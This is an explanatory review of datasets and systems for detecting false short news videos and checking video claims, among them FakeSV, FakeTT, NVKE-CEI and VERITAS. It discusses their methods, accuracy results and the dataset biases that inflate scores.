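Signs of editing are even less useful for identifying false short news videos than false photographs. TikTok and similar platforms give users text boxes, virtual backgrounds and cutting tools, so people edit true and false videos alike. Many false videos also contain genuine footage under a new title, such as a clip of the 2013 flood in Passau posted as "Cologne this morning".

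A content-only detector learns from labelled examples to classify a short news video as fake or real, using only what the platform displays with the post. The best-known dataset is *FakeSV*, which Qi, Bu and colleagues (2022) collected from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Kuaishou, a rival app. It is still the largest Chinese dataset of its kind, according to *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026), which describes a system that also uses outside evidence.

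### From debunking articles to labelled videos

Qi and colleagues started from rumors that fact-checkers had already refuted.

1. They downloaded 99,970 debunking articles from Chinese fact-checking sites, covering January 2011 to January 2022, and dropped those without the word "video".
2. They used text patterns such as "It is rumored on the Internet that" to find the sentence stating each rumor. After removing duplicates, they had 854 event descriptions to use as search queries. One was about Zhejiang Province sending 100,000 ducks to Pakistan to get rid of locusts.
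3. They searched Douyin and Kuaishou for each event and saved the videos with their titles, like counts, up to 100 comments and the publishers' public profiles.
4. Nine postgraduate students sorted 11,603 videos, all shorter than five minutes, into fake, real, debunking and other.

After class balancing, FakeSV contains 1,827 fake, 1,827 real and 1,884 debunking videos about 738 events. Detectors usually only have to tell the fake videos from the real ones.

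Annotators labelled a video fake if it contained misinformation that a debunking article had refuted, and real only if they found official news reports of what it showed. Videos without news value, a checkable claim or enough evidence went into "other", so FakeSV has no verdict for uncertain cases. In a trial round, the annotators reached a high kappa of 0.89. They mostly compared a video with a rumor that someone had already investigated, which is much easier than checking a new claim.

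Because of the rule for real videos, a disproportionate share of them probably come from news organizations and other official accounts. If a passer-by filmed something true that no official outlet reported, the video could not count as real.

The annotators needed the on-screen text to judge 90% of the videos, and needed a transcript of the speech as well for only 2%. The claim therefore appears in writing in most of these videos, and a text model can read it without the footage.

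### What the account and the comments give away

Qi and colleagues found that most publishers of real videos had verified accounts, while most publishers of fake ones did not. Publishers of fake videos also had fewer followers and had posted fewer videos. Comments expressing doubt, such as "Really?", appeared under 18% of the fake videos and 4% of the real ones. The fake videos had lower picture quality, shorter titles and more emotional speech, and were more often near-copies of one another.

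A detector can use any of these differences without checking any facts. For example, a rule that called a video fake if it had a comment expressing doubt would correctly label 18% of the fake videos and 96% of the real ones. On a balanced set, its accuracy would be 57%, which is better than guessing. A simple classifier that used only statistics such as the number of likes, the video's length and the publisher's ratio of followers to accounts followed reached 68.0%.

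Details about the publisher and viewers' comments can be useful. A journalist would also consider who posted a video, and a commenter may recognize old footage. But an eyewitness with a new account can post a true video, and a newspaper's verified account can repeat a rumor. Comments are also scarce when a video first appears, which is when a warning would help most.

### One video through SV-FEND

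To show what a detector could do with all this material, Qi and colleagues built SV-FEND. One of the fake videos in their paper has a title saying that COVID-19 patients had killed themselves by jumping into the sea. SV-FEND would process it as follows:

1. Text. A program reads the words on the screen and adds them to the title. The language model BERT turns each word into a list of numbers.
2. Sound. An audio model called VGGish does the same for short stretches of the soundtrack, including speech, music and background noise.
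3. Frames. An image model, VGG19, describes up to 83 still frames.
4. Clips. Another model, C3D, describes the movement in groups of 16 consecutive frames.
5. Comments. BERT processes up to 23 comments, and the system averages the results, giving more weight to comments with more likes.
6. Publisher. BERT processes the account's description of itself and the platform's note on its verification.

The weight of each comment is

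weight = (likes for the comment + 1) ÷ (likes for all comments + number of comments)

If three comments have eight, one and no likes, their weights are 9/12, 2/12 and 1/12.

SV-FEND then combines the inputs by cross-attention, which uses one input to determine which parts of another matter most. It first links the words with the sound, then the result with the frames. For example, the word "sea" could increase the weight given to frames that show water. A further layer weighs the six summaries against one another, and the last layer turns them into a probability that the video is fake.

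SV-FEND never searches for an earlier copy of the footage. One viewer commented that the video was a few years old, which is the kind of fact a checker would look for. The system can use that comment but cannot test whether it is true.

### How much each input contributed

The next table gives the accuracy of SV-FEND and some reduced versions, averaged over five divisions of the data. Guessing would score about 50%.

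| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 79.3% |
| Everything except comments | 79.1% |
| Everything except sound | 79.0% |
| Everything except publisher | 78.8% |
| Everything except frames and clips | 78.0% |
| Everything except title and on-screen text | 75.4% |
| Title and on-screen text only (BERT) | 76.8% |
| Comments and publisher only | 74.9% |

These results are for models from 2022, and newer systems score much higher, but they are still informative about the dataset. Adding sound, pictures, comments and publisher information raised a text model's accuracy by only 2.5 points. Even that gain is uncertain, because the accuracy of both models varied by about three points between the five divisions.

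The version given only the comments and the publisher's description was correct about three quarters of the time, even though, without the video or its title, it often had no way to identify the claim. This result is the video counterpart of the caption-only models' strong results on COSMOS and NepOOC-M.

Removing any single input reduced performance only slightly, probably because the inputs overlap. For example, a newspaper's video may have a verified account, a formal title and sharp pictures, so a detector that loses one of these signals still has the others. Comments mattered least, and Qi and colleagues suggest this is because there were too few of them. Almost a third of the fake videos had none.

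Gong, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Mining the Social Fabric*, made better use of the publisher data. Their system, DugFND, sorts publishers into 24 groups with similar profiles and links videos about the same or similar events. Adding it to SV-FEND raised accuracy from 79.3% to 85.5%. Without the publisher groups, accuracy was 82.9%. On FakeTT, an English dataset without comments or follower counts, DugFND added only 2.5 points in the same kind of test. More information about the account and the event evidently helps predict the label, but DugFND does not search for evidence about the claim either.

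### Why newer videos were easier

Qi and colleagues obtained these results with an event split, in which no news event appears in both the training and the test set. They also tried a date split, training SV-FEND on the oldest 70% of the videos, validating it on the next 15% and testing it on the newest 15%.

SV-FEND's accuracy rose to 81.1% on the date split, even though the detector had to judge videos posted after the ones it was trained on. Qi and colleagues attribute this to recurring rumors. Of 434 events with debunking videos, 39% had fake videos that appeared after the debunking, and one rumor returned every year around the Mid-Autumn Festival. A date split can put one year's version of a rumor in the training set and the next year's in the test set.

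Gong and colleagues list results for both splits, which make it possible to test this explanation.

| Detector | Trained on FakeSV | Event split | Date split |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (text only) | Yes | 77.3% | 80.8% |
| FANVM | Yes | 75.5% | 82.7% |
| SV-FEND | Yes | 79.3% | 81.1% |
| FakingRecipe | Yes | 79.6% | 84.7% |
| ExMRD | Yes | 80.5% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 67.1% | 66.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | No | 58.1% | 57.5% |

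Every trained detector scored 1.7 to 7.2 points higher on the date split, although it had fewer videos to learn from. The two models not trained on FakeSV did slightly worse on that split, so the newest videos are not simply easier to judge. The trained detectors must have learned something from the older videos that helped with the newer ones, most likely because some of the same events appear in both.

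Recognizing an event is especially useful because most events in these datasets have mainly real or mainly fake videos. Lang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Nip Rumors in the Bud* that one label outnumbered the other by more than four to one in 85.5% of events in FakeSV, 79.0% in FakeTT and 98.4% in FVC, an older collection of videos mostly from YouTube. Most events contained only real or only fake videos.

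If an event has nine fake videos and one real one, a detector that has learned to label every video about that event as fake will be right nine times out of ten, whatever each video shows.

Part of the imbalance is unavoidable, because FakeSV has only about five fake or real videos per event, and an event with a single video can have only one label. Qi and colleagues collected real videos about the debunked events, rather than ordinary news, so that detectors would have to distinguish true from false accounts of the same event. The imbalance undercuts that aim, because most events have few or no videos with one of the two labels.

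The date split therefore partly tests whether a detector can catch a rumor that has resurfaced. The event split better indicates how a detector will perform on a new rumor, but the same publisher can appear in both its training and test sets, so the detector may still learn to recognize accounts.

Papers do not always keep event-split and date-split results separate. *CEVA* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.0% on FakeSV with an event split, compared with 84.7% for FakingRecipe and 86.9% for ExMRD. But the figures for FakingRecipe and ExMRD match the date-split results in Gong and colleagues' table to the second decimal place. Against ExMRD's event-split result, CEVA's lead would be about seven points instead of one.

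### FakeTT and the way fake videos are edited

Bu, Qi and colleagues (2024) built FakeTT in *FakingRecipe* to test detectors on English videos. They searched TikTok for 365 false stories from Snopes reports and found 8,982 candidate videos. At least two annotators judged each video by rules like those for FakeSV, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.827. The final dataset has 1,172 fake and 819 real videos about 286 events. The videos date from May 2019 to March 2024, and all are shorter than three minutes.

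The same team looked for traces of how people make fake videos. Their assumption was that the makers often lack original footage and professional editing skills. They found four differences in FakeSV and broadly the same ones in FakeTT:

- Fake videos more often have emotionally charged sound.
- Their pictures match the accompanying text less closely.
- Their on-screen text has fewer colors.
- Their on-screen text changes in a simpler way, often staying in place for longer.

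FakingRecipe, the detector they built on these findings, has two branches. One examines the choice of material, meaning the mood of the sound and text and the match between text and pictures. The other examines the editing, including where the text sits on the screen and how long each piece of text or footage lasts. The system combines their scores as

final score = selection score × tanh(editing score)

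The tanh function turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so the editing branch can preserve, shrink or reverse the selection branch's score. With a selection score of 2, an editing score of 0.5 gives a final score of about 0.92, and an editing score of −0.5 gives about −0.92.

Bu and colleagues split the videos by date and gave every detector only each video's content, without comments or publisher data. The last row of the table is calculated from their recall figures, which imply that 56% of the FakeSV test videos are fake and 67% of the FakeTT test videos are real.

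| System | FakeSV | FakeTT |
|---|---|---|
| FakingRecipe | 85.4% | 79.2% |
| Selection branch only | 83.9% | 77.9% |
| Editing branch only | 82.5% | 71.2% |
| SV-FEND | 80.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4V, without training | 69.2% | 58.7% |
| Always the most common label | 56.1% | 66.9% |

On FakeSV, the editing branch alone beat SV-FEND. The branch also receives the words and pictures in each segment, so its score does not come from layout alone. On FakeTT, it was only about four percentage points more accurate than answering "real" every time, though its macro-F1 of 69.8% means it could tell real and fake videos apart to some extent.

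Two fake videos from FakeSV show how the branches work together. The first had polished production, and the editing branch classified it as real, but the selection branch detected emotional wording in the title, such as "what a heinous act", and the system correctly labelled the video fake. The second had neutral wording, which misled the selection branch, but its sparse pictures and plain text led the editing branch to the right answer.

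Neither branch checked what had happened. A true news report can call a crime heinous, and an inexperienced eyewitness can post a plain-looking video of a real event.

AI-generated video may weaken these clues further, because someone can generate footage to suit a false story instead of reusing an old clip that only roughly fits. In *From Cheap Fakes to Pure Synthesis*, Luo, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch between text and pictures, with higher values meaning a greater mismatch. The average was 0.056 for real FakeSV videos and 0.060 for the original fakes. When the team generated new footage for the same false stories, the average fell to 0.057.

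### Moving to another platform

If detectors learn the habits of one platform's users, they should do worse on another platform. Lang and colleagues checked this by training detectors on one of three datasets and testing them on the other two.

Their third dataset, FVC (Fake Video Corpus), dates from 2018. Its makers labelled 380 videos, then searched YouTube, Facebook and Twitter for their titles in several languages to find related videos. This probably explains why almost every event in it is so one-sided, since a search for the title of a fake video will mostly find copies of it. The original collection had 2,916 fake and 2,090 real videos, but many links no longer work, and Lang and colleagues used 1,633 fake and 1,131 real videos. FakeSV has also lost videos, and Luo, Lan and their co-authors could download only 3,318 of its 3,654 fake and real ones.

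| Trained on | Tested on | SV-FEND | FakingRecipe | RADAR | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeTT | FakeSV | 53.5% | 62.5% | 67.6% | 50.1% |
| FVC | FakeSV | 57.3% | 60.2% | 66.9% | 50.1% |
| FakeSV | FakeTT | 63.0% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 58.9% |
| FVC | FakeTT | 56.3% | 62.0% | 65.5% | 58.9% |
| FakeTT | FVC | 58.5% | 60.2% | 63.4% | 59.1% |
| FakeSV | FVC | 61.0% | 63.0% | 66.7% | 59.1% |

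(The last column follows from the number of fake and real videos in each dataset.)

SV-FEND scored about 80% on FakeSV when trained on it, but 53.5% when trained on FakeTT instead. In two of the six tests, it did worse than giving every video the same label. FakingRecipe always beat that baseline, but by only one to four points on FakeTT and FVC.

Lang and colleagues list both FakeTT and FVC as English, yet the detectors transferred no better between those two datasets than between Chinese and English ones, so language is not the only obstacle. The platforms, years and topics also differ, and the clues can change with them. For example, fake videos in FakeTT had a marked tendency toward cheerful sound, a pattern that Bu and colleagues did not find in FakeSV.

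Lang and colleagues' RADAR system adjusts a trained detector to new videos without their labels. When the detector's prediction for a video is uncertain, RADAR finds similar new videos with more confident predictions, uses those predictions to give the uncertain video a provisional label, and updates the detector with that label. RADAR had the best score in all six tests. When the new videos arrived one event at a time, which is closer to real use, its accuracy was between 60.8% and 65.8%, clearly better than most of the unadapted detectors, though at least a third of its verdicts were still wrong.

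Larger models transfer better between datasets. In *Self-Reflective Multi-modal Reasoning for Short-Video Fake News Detection*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL to explain its verdicts, and translated the training material so that it would not depend on one language. The model's accuracy on FakeSV was 91.3% when trained on FakeSV and 76.2% when trained on FakeTT. Its accuracy on FakeTT was 92.3% when trained on FakeTT and 72.2% when trained on FakeSV.

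After the second drop, the model's accuracy of 72.2% is only about five points higher than it would get by always answering "real", because about two thirds of the FakeTT test videos in the date split that Xu and colleagues used are real. The model did worst on specialized topics such as health or science. Its accuracy on the 56 FakeTT test videos in that group fell from 92.9% to 48.2%.

### A police drill and an explosion

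SV-FEND missed a fake video whose title described an emergency by West Lake in Hangzhou, with special police waiting for reinforcements. The footage was genuine but showed a police drill. Qi and colleagues use the case to argue for combining detection with fact-checking, since a system without outside information is unlikely to identify the event as a drill.

The footage itself can sometimes help. Yang and colleagues describe another video of a West Lake drill, whose title praised armed police for subduing a criminal. Their system, CEVA, selects six frames that closely match the text and six others that may show more of the surroundings. The second group included people filming at close range and barriers holding back onlookers, which suggested an organized event. Adding these frames and a written description of them raised CEVA's estimated probability that the video was fake from 0.39 to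 0.84.

Using the barriers as evidence comes closer to checking the claim than counting followers does, because the barriers relate to what happened. They are weak evidence, since police also put up barriers at real emergencies.

CEVA failed on a single-shot video of an explosion where someone had replaced a name in the story. It gave the video only a 0.27 probability of being fake. The explosion was real and matched the title, and nothing in the picture contradicted the new name. To detect the replacement, a system would need an earlier copy of the clip or a news report about the explosion.

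## Checking short videos against outside evidence

A system needs evidence from outside the post to detect the replaced name in the explosion video. NVKE-CEI, the system in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content*, searches the web for that evidence. Like earlier detectors, it also analyses content and trains on labelled videos.

### One video through NVKE-CEI

One of the paper's examples is a fake video that claims to show a Chinese-made robot dancing, as proof that China leads the world in robotics. NVKE-CEI handles it in four steps:

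1. A selector picks eight still frames from points where the picture or the on-screen text changes.
2. GPT-4o acts as a content checker. It looks for contradictions between picture, text and sound, signs of editing, errors of logic and manipulative wording. Here it noticed that the dancer looked human. It returns a probability that the video is fake.
3. A second copy of GPT-4o, the evidence checker, writes search queries, and another step makes them more specific. Here that step added the 499-yuan ticket price and the four-hour wait. Each search returns up to five results from before the story was fact-checked. The checker can search again before it gives its own probability. In this case it found several sources saying that people had performed the dance.
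4. A small neural network, the judge, combines all this material into a verdict. Unlike the two checkers, it has learned from labelled videos in the same dataset.

Sending every frame to a language model is expensive, and a random sample can miss a caption that appears for two seconds. The selector therefore uses CLIP to compare each frame with the next:

similarity = 0.5 × picture similarity + 0.5 × text similarity

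If the picture barely changes (0.98) but a new caption replaces the old one (0.40), the result is 0.69. The selector finds the points where this number rises or falls most sharply and keeps the frames on either side. It can miss gradual changes. When the team withheld the frames of the robot video, the evidence checker searched for general phrases such as "Chinese Robot Expo", and the system classified the video as real.

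The judge gives each video a score for "real" and a score for "fake", then adds the checkers' opinions to the second:

final fake score = judge's fake score + γ × (content log-odds + evidence log-odds) ÷ 2

A checker's log-odds are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is its probability that the video is fake. The weight γ is learned in training. If the checkers give probabilities of 80% and 60%, their log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, which average 0.90. With γ at 1, the judge can still overrule both checkers and make the final verdict "real" if its score for "real" is more than 0.90 above its score for "fake".

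### How much the search added

The table gives the accuracies the paper reports for NVKE-CEI and some of the systems it was compared with. The last row is calculated from the labels of the test videos.

| System | Searches the web | Trained on the dataset | FakeSV | FakeTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | No | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4o | No | No | 65.2% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | No | 69.7% | 72.2% |
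| CoRAG | Yes | No | 33.3% | 67.2% |
| 3MFact | Yes | No | 81.2% | 76.6% |
| FakingRecipe | No | Yes | 84.6% | 79.0% |
| ExMRD | No | Yes | 84.9% | 84.3% |
| NVKE-CEI | Yes | Yes | 85.6% | 86.6% |
| Always the most common label | No | – | 56.1% | 66.9% |

NVKE-CEI's lead over ExMRD is four videos out of 542 on FakeSV and seven out of 299 on FakeTT. ExMRD has a language model turn the video into text and reason about it step by step, using only what the model already knows. The lead on FakeSV may not be real. The test set has the same share of fake videos as FakeSV's date split, so it may be that split, and Gong and colleagues list ExMRD at 86.9% there, higher than NVKE-CEI's score.

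The scoring probably made some untrained models look worse than they are. When evidence was thin or contradictory, they sometimes answered that they could not tell, and the paper says it counts such answers as wrong. This may be why CoRAG scored far below random guessing on FakeSV. However, the paper also says that its accuracy figures cover only definite answers, which contradicts that rule.

The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy NVKE-CEI lost when the team removed one part at a time.

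| Part removed | FakeSV | FakeTT |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting of search queries | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Frame selection | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Content checker | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Evidence checker | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Training of the judge | 5.9 | 11.2 |

The evidence checker contributed more to NVKE-CEI than the content checker, so the search was useful. But without the search, NVKE-CEI scored 79.9% on FakeSV, almost five points below FakingRecipe, which never searches, so the search mostly made up for weaker content analysis.

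### When the judge overrules both checkers

The paper also reports how often each combination of checker verdicts, final verdict and correct label occurred, so readers can calculate how accurate each checker was by itself.

| | FakeSV: fake videos caught | FakeSV: real videos recognized | FakeSV: accuracy | FakeTT: fake videos caught | FakeTT: real videos recognized | FakeTT: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
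| Evidence checker | 71% | 60% | 66.4% | 86% | 50% | 61.5% |
| Content checker | 50% | 94% | 69.6% | 55% | 64% | 60.9% |
| Full system | 92% | 77% | 85.6% | 82% | 89% | 86.6% |

On FakeTT, both checkers were less accurate than a system that labels every video "real". The evidence checker labeled 101 of the 200 real videos fake.

One reason is that it treated a failed search as evidence of fabrication. A real video in FakeSV described a construction worker pierced from armpit to head by a steel rod. The evidence checker found no credible report of the accident and concluded that the video was probably false, although a local accident may never appear in search results. AVeriTeC's guidelines warn against this inference in the Kenyan curfew example. The content checker also called the video fake, because it judged the injury improbable. In another case, it rejected a real video of President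 Biden dated 29 February 2024 because it wrongly treated February as having only 28 days that year.

The judge was much more accurate than the checkers whose work it read. The same counts show how its accuracy varied with theirs.

| Checkers that were right | FakeSV: videos | FakeSV: judge's accuracy | FakeTT: videos | FakeTT: judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 278 | 88% | 134 | 92% |
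| One | 181 | 83% | 98 | 87% |
| Neither | 83 | 84% | 67 | 76% |

On FakeSV, the judge did almost as well when both checkers were wrong as when both were right, which suggests that its final verdict did not depend mainly on their findings. It overruled both checkers correctly 70 times and wrongly 34 times. On FakeTT, the counts were 51 and 11.

Part of this skill is probably knowledge of the dataset. On FakeSV, where most test videos are fake, 65 of the 70 correct reversals changed "real" to "fake". On FakeTT, where most are real, 41 of the 51 changed "fake" to "real". According to the paper, the task often requires capturing "subtle, dataset-specific distribution biases", such as particular wording, which it gives as a reason for using a trained judge. Learning such biases raises the score on similar videos but does not help establish whether the event happened.

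The judge can also have legitimate reasons to overrule a checker. It receives the search results, so it could detect a refutation that the evidence checker misread. It also uses the checkers' probabilities, which contain more information than their yes-or-no verdicts. Even with an untrained judge, the system scored 79.7% on FakeSV and 75.4% on FakeTT, well above either checker. Training the judge on one dataset and testing it on the other would help show how much it relies on patterns specific to one dataset, but the paper reports no such test.

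NVKE-CEI presents the two checkers' reasoning as the explanation for its verdict, even when the judge overrules both checkers and their reasoning supports the opposite verdict. This happened for 19% of the FakeSV videos and 21% of the FakeTT videos. GPT-4o rated the explanations for FakeTT between 4.7 and 5 out of 5 on every quality, but the paper acknowledges that these ratings do not show whether an explanation reflects the judge's decision.

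### TRUE: recording the reasons for a verdict

FakeSV includes a label for each video but not the reasoning behind it. *Pioneering Explainable Video Fact-Checking with a New Dataset* (Niu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRUE, a dataset of 1,097 true and 1,828 false claims about videos. The claims were fact-checked by Snopes between 2016 and 2024, and the dataset includes the reasons and evidence from each Snopes article. "False" includes miscaptioned videos and claims that Snopes rated a mixture of true and false. The team left out unproven claims, so TRUE has no verdict for insufficient evidence.

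One claim is that a video from a 2009 air show shows an F-18 fighter jet breaking the sound barrier. The footage is genuine and shows a cone of vapor around the plane, which many people associate with a sonic boom. The recorded reasons are that such a cone can form below the speed of sound and that rules ban supersonic flight over land, neither of which a viewer could learn from the video alone.

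Niu and colleagues also built 3MFact, which needs no training on labelled videos. A small multimodal model, MiniCPM-V 2.6, describes the video. GPT-4o mini then decides whether the information is sufficient to judge the claim, and if not, it writes a question. MiniCPM-V answers questions about the footage, and a Google search handles the rest. The system ranks search results by

score = 0.25 × website quality + 0.25 × newness + 0.5 × relevance

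and keeps the top three. It repeats this for up to three rounds before giving a verdict with reasons.

On 433 test claims, 3MFact reached 79.6% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 70.0% without web search and to 76.2% when it could not query MiniCPM-V about the footage. Removing the initial description of the video lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. SV-FEND, which does not search the web, scored 62.8%, with the same precision and recall as a system that answers "false" every time.

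The gain from searching may be inflated, because the search could have found the fact check that supplied the label. The paper describes no rule that excludes Snopes articles or pages published after the claim, and the ranking favors newer pages. GPT-4o mini may also have seen some of these articles in training, a problem that Rothermel and colleagues address by testing models on newer claims. 3MFact's 81.2% on FakeSV is better evidence for searching, because the NVKE-CEI team limited the search to material from before the fact check.

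### GroundLie360: finding the false part

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A New Dataset and Benchmark for Grounding Multimodal Misinformation*, used Snopes articles to label 995 true and 1,049 false videos. Their dataset, GroundLie360, shows which part of a video is wrong, which a verdict of "false" alone does not tell a viewer. It covers six types of falsehood: false titles, false speech, misleading cuts, computer-generated images, text that contradicts the video, and text that the video does not support. Annotators also marked the false words, the affected seconds or the altered area of the picture.

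A video can have several labels. For example, a clip of the Passau flood titled "Cologne this morning" would have a false title. If a street sign in the clip named a square in Passau, the title would also contradict the video. Without such a clue, the video would not support the title. More than 60% of the samples Yang and colleagues analyzed for falsehoods had two types of falsehood at once.

The team's own system, FakeMark, uses GPT-4o mini and an 8-billion-parameter multimodal model to analyze the text, the footage and how well the two match. It does not search the web. FakeMark's accuracy was 62.9%, compared with 71.5% for SV-FEND and 76.1% for FakingRecipe, which were both trained on part of the dataset. The comparison is approximate because FakeMark was tested on all the videos and the other two on 15% of them.

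FakeMark did much worse at explaining what was false. Its F1 was 53.0% for recognizing false titles and 10.5% for recognizing misleading cuts. It scored 39.6% for marking the false words in a title and 2.4% for locating a misleading cut. An ordinary cut and a misleading one can look identical, so a system may need the original footage to tell them apart. GroundLie360 uses outside evidence to set its labels, but none of these results shows what a system could do with that evidence.

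### RAVM: when the claim and the video agree

Many detectors look for a mismatch between a video and its text. *VMD-FACT* (2026) removes most of these mismatches from its dataset, RAVM, which combines authentic claim-video pairs with AI-generated ones. The manipulation may affect the claim, the video, the sound or the relation between them.

To make a false pair, a language model changes one thing in a real claim, such as replacing a place or reversing cause and effect, and writes a description that supports the new version. A video generator then produces a matching clip. Other models rate the clip's quality and its fit with the claim, and predict whether the pair is fake. Another model uses their feedback to improve the instructions for the video generator.

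One false claim is that Oktoberfest, the world's biggest beer festival, is under way in Berlin. A generated clip of a beer festival matches this description, so to reject the claim, a system needs stored or retrieved information that Oktoberfest takes place in Munich.

Detecting that AI made the clip would not determine the label either, because RAVM also pairs generated videos with true claims. One such claim reports an investigation into the safety record of a livestock ship that had sunk two years earlier, and the pair is labelled real even though the video is synthetic.

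*VMD-FACT* reports that Gemini 2.0 judged 68.07% of the pairs correctly. Six language models that read only the claims were right 49% to 65% of the time, so models without special training could not reliably judge the claims from their wording alone. A trained detector might still find clues in the wording, since a language model wrote many of the false claims. The paper's own model, IEEG, connects evidence from the post with fact-checking results in a graph and outperformed the general models. Gemini 2.0 is several generations old, so its score is weak evidence of how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

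### Searching for the original footage

*When Seeing Is Not Believing* tests newer models on a harder task, in which they must find related videos and explain what someone changed. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) made 222 misleading videos for this test, EVID-Bench, by cutting, reordering or combining real footage or by adding AI-generated material. They kept only videos whose manipulation GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could not detect from the video alone. Each video has three to five false points to identify.

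The test system samples frames, writes a search query, compares the videos it finds with the original post and searches again if something remains unexplained. With GPT-5.5, the best of nine models, it identified 61.4% of the false points but found every point in only 43.2% of the videos. The task is hard for people too. On a subset of 54 videos, three researchers with editing experience identified 57.5% of the points and fully explained 37.0% of the videos.

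Results depended heavily on the type of manipulation. GPT-5.5 found 98.9% of the points when someone had added footage from elsewhere to exaggerate or play down an event, but 11.1% when someone had swapped a face. Models often noticed AI-generated scenes but mistook them for footage from another real video.

GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64 frames and six rounds of searching. Using 128 frames or more rounds lowered its score, which Yu and colleagues attribute to distracting details and irrelevant results. Reverse image search was less useful than it is for photographs. Google Lens found the source footage for 26% of the videos, while the best text search found it for 60%.

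The system also made mistakes after finding the right source. It often stopped searching before checking whether the source explained everything that was false. Sometimes it compared the correct videos but reported an irrelevant difference, such as subtitle format. It also wrongly reported manipulation in 5.0% of 60 authentic videos with Claude Opus 4.6 and 16.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These errors occurred most often in everyday clips and product reviews, where ordinary cuts may have looked suspicious.

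## VERITAS: testing on claims newer than the model

Contamination is a growing problem for fixed test sets. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some models can now reproduce complete questions and answers from published tests. Rothermel and colleagues designed VERITAS to avoid this problem. Every quarter, their software adds 1,000 recently fact-checked claims, so developers can test a model on claims made after its knowledge cutoff.

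The collection starts in January 2020 and covers 54 languages, with about 40% of the claims in English. Nearly half of the claims come with images or videos. Processing each quarter's claims costs about $600, and the team has promised to continue until at least the end of 2028. The latest published results appear to be for the first quarter of 2026. *Best Paper Awards for hessian.AI Researchers*, which reports a prize for VERITAS at a conference in July 2026, gives the size as 25,000 claims, which fits the 25 quarters through early 2026 at about 1,000 claims each.

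### Seven automated stages

1. Find fact checks. The software collected about 371,000 that carry ClaimReview markup, published between 2016 and 2025.
2. Check the publisher. It keeps only organizations that belong to one of two professional networks of fact-checkers, which removed 15% of the total.
3. Download the articles. A small language model strips out menus, advertisements and cookie notices.
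4. Find the original post. ClaimReview links to it in only 13.3% of cases, so another model looks for links in the article, including links to archived copies. The software dropped 98,000 fact checks because it could not retrieve any post.
5. Rewrite the claim. Published claim texts are often incomplete or give away the verdict, as in "Fake video of a flood". A model turns each into a self-contained statement with up to four images or videos. Other models then check the result, and they rejected 28%.
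6. Score the claim. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick each read the fact-checking article and score the claim. The software averages the four scores, but discards the claim if they differ by more than 1.
7. Balance the labels. Models rewrite some false claims as true ones, so that each quarter has equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable claims.

The labels therefore translate journalists' rulings into a common scale. If a journalist was wrong, the label will be wrong too.

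### Scoring integrity from −1 to 1

In the sixth stage, the models score each claim on up to four criteria: whether the image or video is authentic, whether the text presents it in the right context, whether the statement is true, and whether it is free of omissions that would change the reader's impression. Each score ranges from −1 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly), with 0 for complete uncertainty. The overall score, called integrity, is the lowest of the last three. A claim with an integrity score below −1/3 is "compromised", and one with a score above 1/3 is "intact".

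The Cologne post would get 1 for authenticity and −1 for context. The models would stop there and give it an integrity of −1. Morgan Griffith's claim about falling US emissions, which has no image, might get 1 for truth and −2/3 for omissions, giving it an integrity of −2/3. The separate scores show that the problem is an omission, whereas AVeriTeC's "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" label does not.

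VERITAS measures a system's performance by its mean squared error:

error = average of (system's score − correct score)²

If the correct score is −1 and the system answers 1, the difference of 2 is squared, which adds 4 to the sum before averaging. A system that completely reverses one answer in 22 and gets the others exactly right has an error of 4 ÷ 22 = 0.18. A system whose answers are all on the correct side but 0.42 too close to 0 would also have an error of about 0.18, so the error alone does not show how many answers are reversed.

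Always answering 0 gives an error of about 1, and always answering −1 gives about 2, because half of the claims are intact. Rothermel and colleagues regard an error of 0.10, equivalent to one reversed answer in 40, as a reasonable threshold for acceptable fact-checking.

Under squared error, an uncertain system can do better by giving a less extreme score. For example, a system might estimate a 75% chance that a claim's correct score is −1 and a 25% chance that it is 1. If it answers −1, its expected error is 0.25 × 4 = 1. If it answers −0.5, its expected error is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 2.25 = 0.75. The AVeriTeC contests gave no such credit for a cautious answer.

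Only 94 claims in VERITAS have "not enough information" as the correct answer. Fact-checkers seldom publish such verdicts, and the sixth stage removes claims on which the models strongly disagree. VERITAS therefore shows little about how systems handle claims that cannot be settled on the available evidence, which were among the hardest for the contest systems.

### True claims written by a model

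Fact-checkers publish few true claims, so VERITAS has only 147 original claims labeled intact. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote nearly all the other intact claims by using the fact checks to correct the text of false claims, while keeping the image or video. For the Cologne post, the corrected text might be "This photograph shows a flooded street in Passau in June 2013."

A corrected claim may be longer or more careful than something a person would post, and a system could learn to recognize that style. To reduce the risk, the software uses a model to check whether each corrected claim is relevant, not too specific and worth sharing. This check rejected 21% of them. Rothermel and colleagues also compared how two models did on original and corrected claims.

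| | Original true claims | Corrected claims | Original false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 147 | 300 | 300 |
| GPT-5.2: error | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.2: accuracy | 71.4% | 66.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro: error | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro: accuracy | 88.4% | 83.7% | 74.7% |

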